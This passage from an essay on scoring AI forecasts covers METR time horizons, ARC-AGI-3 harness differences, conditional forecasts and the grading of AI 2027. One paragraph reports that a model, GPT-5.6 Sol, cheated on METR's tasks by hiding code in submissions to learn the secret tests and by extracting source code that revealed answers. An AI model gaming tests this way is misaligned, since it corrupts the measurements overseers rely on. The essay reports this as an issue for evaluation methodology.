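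A commenter whom Zvi cites replied that a model must be good enough to use, not just the least bad one available. Zvi agrees but thinks this one is good enough. He adds that most other claims about the future of AI would fare worse under the same scrutiny, because anyone who asked what they were based on would soon find that somebody had made them up.

Another defender, who works on AI governance, accepted most of titotal's technical points but not the advice to prefer plans robust to extreme uncertainty. The defender argued that what is possible in government policy over the next five years differs greatly from what is possible over thirty, so there may be no plan that suits both. On this view, doing nothing also carries risk, and a flawed forecast can justify modest precautions if being caught unprepared would do much more harm than acting too early.

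Stark could accept some of this. He allows that subjective probabilities may be workable for personal decisions, such as how to bet one's own money, and the choice of law school is one of these. But he denies that one person's probabilities should carry weight with anyone who has no reason to trust that person's judgement. Similarly, titotal's main worry was that a casual reader could take the graphs and simulations in *AI 2027* for well-founded science. Nearly a million people had visited its website within weeks.

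The forecasters adjust the simulations' results using their own judgment. In 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. When a reader asked why his dates differ from Kokotajlo's, he replied that the biggest reason outside the model was probably "a pure vibes-level difference" (AI Futures Project).

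Stark is therefore right about where many of the inputs come from, and Lifland is right that leaving out the model would not remove them. An unexplained date of 2030 also depends on a doubling time and a threshold, but nobody can check them. Because the forecasters published their program, titotal could find the 10 per cent figure, vary it and expose a nine-month error. Readers who use such a model should likewise vary the inputs that matter most, and treat the median date as no more precise than the guesses behind it allow.

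## Scoring AI forecasts when the conditions and measurements change

Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. None did. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts, marks this one false. But the forecast also implied a 0.4 probability that none would, so the outcome doesn't contradict it. Composite models also give their dates as probabilities, which raises the same problem.

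### A rule for rejecting probabilities

Popper conceded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no observation strictly contradicts a statement of probability, since even a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row. He proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists decide beforehand which results are improbable enough under a hypothesis to treat as forbidden, and reject the hypothesis if such a result keeps occurring.

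Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 intervals and claims that each has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. If she is right, and the questions are independent, the probability that she misses five or more is 0.04. A critic can announce in advance that five or more misses will count as a refutation. If her intervals contain the true value only 60 per cent of the time, the probability of five or more misses is 0.95, so the test would very likely detect that much overconfidence. A single interval would be a much weaker test, because even a forecaster whose claim is true misses one time in ten.

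AI forecasts seldom provide 20 independent questions. Most of the questions depend on the same few companies and the same trend, so one surprise can cause many misses. The wait can also be long. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a date by which they were 90 per cent sure that their coding milestone, the Automated Coder, would have arrived. Kokotajlo's date was April 2030, Halstead's January 2050 and Lifland's October 2070. A critic who rejects a forecast only when it gave the actual result less than a 10 per cent chance would have to wait 44 years to reject Lifland's because the milestone was late.

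Comparing forecasters is quicker. Lifland gave a 0.5 probability that the system would arrive before January 2030, and Kokotajlo gave a little under 0.9. If it has not arrived by then, the Bayes factor favors Lifland by nearly 5 to 1. If it has, the factor favors Kokotajlo by about 1.8 to 1. Either result would show whose judgment to trust more, though it would not refute either forecaster.

### How scoring rules work

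A *scoring rule* turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, common in weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The event didn't happen, so McLau's forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36, while a sceptic's forecast of 0.05 would have scored 0.0025. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. McLau scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and the sceptic would have scored ln 0.95, or −0.05.

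Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 0.7 and states q. Her expected logarithmic score is

0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. If she exaggerates and states 0.9, it falls to −0.76. If she claims certainty, she risks a score of minus infinity.

For a quantity such as a time horizon, the score uses the probability density at the measured value. For example, two forecasts might give probabilities for the longest horizon at 80 per cent success by some date. Forecast A puts 90 per cent of its probability evenly on 3 to 4 hours and the other 10 per cent evenly on 1 to 11 hours. Forecast B spreads all of its probability evenly over 1 to 11 hours.

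| Result | Density under A | Density under B | A divided by B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 hours | 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 | 0.1 | 9.1 | +2.21 |
| elsewhere from 1 to 11 hours | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The ratio in the fourth column is the Bayes factor, and the difference in scores is its logarithm. Forecast A gains more when it is right because it would have lost so much if it were wrong. Over many questions like this one, A has the higher total score only if the result falls in the narrow range more than 51 per cent of the time.

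A range of 3 to 4 hours is close to real forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon by the end of 2026. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively, when the longest horizon at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The score for such a forecast depends on what METR eventually reports, which depends on more than the AI system.

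### One model, several horizons

METR can't time an AI system as one times a pendulum. It has to infer the horizon from successes and failures on about 230 tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve it fits to each system amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (β no longer describes correlations in text.) The 80 per cent horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of 12 hours, and METR's figures for it imply a β of about 0.6, which puts its 80 per cent horizon at about 1.2 hours. With a β of 1 and the same h, it would be 3 hours.

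Until March 2026, METR's program mistakenly included a term that penalised steep curves. Correcting this lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed. METR then tried other modelling choices that seemed just as reasonable, and the estimate for Opus 4.6, the strongest model on its list, changed the most.

| How METR calculates the result | 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
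|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the tasks' human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5.3 hours |

The second row is the strangest, because a model that never failed an easy task would be better than Opus 4.6 and yet get a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks. The third row depends mostly on a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. The correction in the last two rows is very uncertain, and METR warns against relying on its exact size. But the human times do need some correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours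 or more, and METR estimated the rest.

METR finds that reasonable analytical choices mostly keep the result inside its published error range, which often extends a factor of two in both directions. This suggests that METR reports its uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't help much in scoring a narrow forecast. Other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80 per cent horizon. If one curve gives 3.5 hours and another gives 7, forecast A beats forecast B by 9.1 to 1 on the first and loses by 10 to 1 on the second. One participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that estimates of the 80 per cent horizon already depended mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

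Cheating has an even larger effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
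|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

The first and last figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below that horizon by the first count but far above it by the other two.

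A forecaster could settle this by writing "according to METR's standard method" into her forecast, which would make the answer 11.3 hours. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so rewriting a prompt could change a model's horizon.

### One model, two test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that a player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which keep the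 model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations.

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize explains that the standard harness is used to compare models under equal conditions, while the other is used to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker intended. A forecast of a score above 90 per cent by the end of 2026 would therefore be correct with OpenAI's features but not with the standard harness.

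TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a comparison that soon became widely repeated, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the standard one, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. The improvement was large either way, but a forecaster who took her baseline from one harness and her result from the other would overestimate it.

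Sometimes the thing to be measured disappears. One question in a survey on what AI would do in 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the persuasion category that April, so the organisers could not score anyone's answer.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

The August dates for the Automated Coder assume that AI companies go "as fast as is technically feasible". That month, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a broader pause, so the condition no longer strictly holds.

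Such a condition is acceptable in principle. If a chemist predicts that a mixture will boil at 80 degrees at normal pressure, her prediction isn't refuted when the mixture boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. She states her auxiliary assumption about pressure openly, and anyone with a barometer can check it without knowing the boiling temperature. The condition also often holds, so her prediction gets tested.

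The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is much harder to check. No company ever goes that fast, since it could always have bought more chips or skipped a safety test. Unless the forecasters say how much delay counts, they could blame any late arrival on a pause, just as a physicist could blame any pendulum period on unspecified disturbances. Lifland and his colleagues called the condition a clarification of what they were forecasting, so readers of the earlier forecasts may not have known about it.

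One remedy is to limit how much delay the condition can excuse. If companies stop training for two months in total, the forecasters might allow the date to slip by two months, or by three if restarting takes time. A system that arrives two years late would still count as a miss. The condition can excuse only a late arrival. If the Automated Coder appears sooner than the forecasters thought likely, a slowdown makes their error worse, because the system would have appeared even sooner without it.

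A forecaster can also give the probability of the condition. Suppose she puts the chance of a system arriving by the end of 2028 at 0.8 if there is no long pause and at 0.3 if there is one, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall forecast is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

A judge can score that figure whatever companies do. He can also score her forecast of the pause and whichever of the two conditional forecasts applies. If she publishes only the 0.8, nobody can score her forecast after a pause.

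### How the forecasts for 2025 did

The survey with the missing persuasion category has the clearest record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of its 421 respondents with the results at the end of 2025. Most of the respondents were fairly new to the field.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
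| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

In all six rows, the median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. A tougher baseline would extend each measure's past trend. The revenue forecast fell short by almost half, partly because the starting value was out of date. The three companies were actually taking in about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even with that starting value and growth at the high end of what people were assuming, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion.

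The benchmark results also did little to settle the disagreement about when machines will outdo human workers at every task, because people who expected this by 2030 forecast the scores about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can believe that test scores will rise quickly and still doubt that high scores will make AI systems able to replace researchers, so a good forecast of the scores is no evidence for an earlier or a later date.

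### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story with many parts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. If a scenario makes 15 independent predictions, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all of them come true is under 4 per cent, so we would learn little from finding that at least one had failed.

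*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A value of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall progress in 2025 was put at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but they reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and its valuation was behind.

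The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their reason is decent, but they were grading their own work and knew what result each method would give.

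The grade for time horizons shows the same problem more clearly. METR's 80 per cent horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph published with *AI 2027*, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecasters had drawn the published curve in error. They can reasonably report both figures, but the published curve is the fairer test of what was predicted, because it was the only one readers had seen in 2025. A third grade, for how much AI speeds up research, was very low. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start, not because growth had been slow.

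In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. AI progress had also been faster than individual forecasters expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two consecutive rounds of new models that exceeded its author's expectations.

### A result with a 4 per cent chance

A larger surprise followed in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large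 by November at less than 4 per cent.

The August model failed under a rule that rejects any model that gave the observed result a probability of less than 5 per cent. The forecasters accept that it was wrong and discuss several possible reasons, without reaching a firm conclusion. They continued to use it with the same settings, running it many times and discarding every run that didn't show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date of a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, was February 2027.

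The forecasters selected these runs for agreeing with the November estimate, so the agreement is accommodation and isn't evidence for the model. Selecting runs is a legitimate way to update a trusted model. It is riskier here because fewer than 4 in 100 runs match the estimate, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and a model that was wrong about the speed-up may also be wrong about its effects. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

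The figure of 1.7 is also a judgment rather than a measurement. METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, the part due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 (1.3^0.8) to 2.4 (3^0.8). At the low end, the August model might not have failed.

All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below one half. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace in public. If he is right, the forecasters were surprised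 partly because they had discounted evidence they already had.

The horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be scored until the year ends. The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months or so after the survey. That is about 1.2 doublings, or a doubling time of nearly seven months, which is close to METR's original trend. A doubling time of four months would lead to about 6 hours. There may be no good measurement to decide between them, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may publish results late or skip some models.

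### What a testable forecast has to state

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but its author had to restate the prediction to make it falsifiable. He also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which let readers notice a failing forecast before its final date, by which time they may already have acted on it.

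A forecast needs to describe the test as well as name the quantity being predicted. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions, one of which is that AI will play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The prediction rules out special training for the game and any software that helps the AI more than an existing public project's software does. When Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May and Claude Fable finished another in June, the author could check both results against these conditions and had to use judgment only about how fast a typical ten-year-old plays.

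Suppose someone wants to forecast METR's longest 80 per cent horizon on 1 July 2027. She starts from 1.5 hours on 1 May 2026 and assumes a doubling every four months, which gives 3.5 doublings and a horizon of 17 hours. Her simple baseline is the old trend of one doubling every seven months, which gives 6 hours. She then lists her assumptions, starting with the one she trusts least.

| Assumption | Her confidence | Forecast if it is false | What would make her give it up |
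|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes a usable figure, with cheating counted as failure | 0.6 | none | METR publishes no figure or calls it unreliable |
| Companies pause training for less than two months in total | 0.7 | 8.5 hours after four months of pauses | announcements of longer pauses |
| The horizon doubles every four months | 0.8 | 6 hours if it doubles every seven | a figure below 10 hours without long pauses |

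The limit of 10 hours lies about halfway between 6 and 17 on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 95 per cent interval extends a factor of two in each direction, a true horizon of 17 hours would produce a reading below 10 about 7 per cent of the time, and a true horizon of 6 hours would produce one above 10 about as often. A single reading could therefore distinguish the two trends fairly well if METR doesn't change its method in the meantime. It might, so she should name the versions of the tasks and the program, and say what she will do if METR replaces them.

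Her low confidence in the first assumption is justified, because none of METR's tasks takes people longer than 30 hours and a horizon of 17 hours would be close to that limit. If the three assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only 0.34. She should publish that probability with the 17-hour forecast, because otherwise readers will think she is much more confident than she is.

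A measured horizon of 5 hours would then count against the four-month trend, and the forecaster would have little room to blame cheating, pauses or the shape of METR's curve. It would count against a claim that AI will replace programmers by 2029 only if she had also said what horizon that requires.
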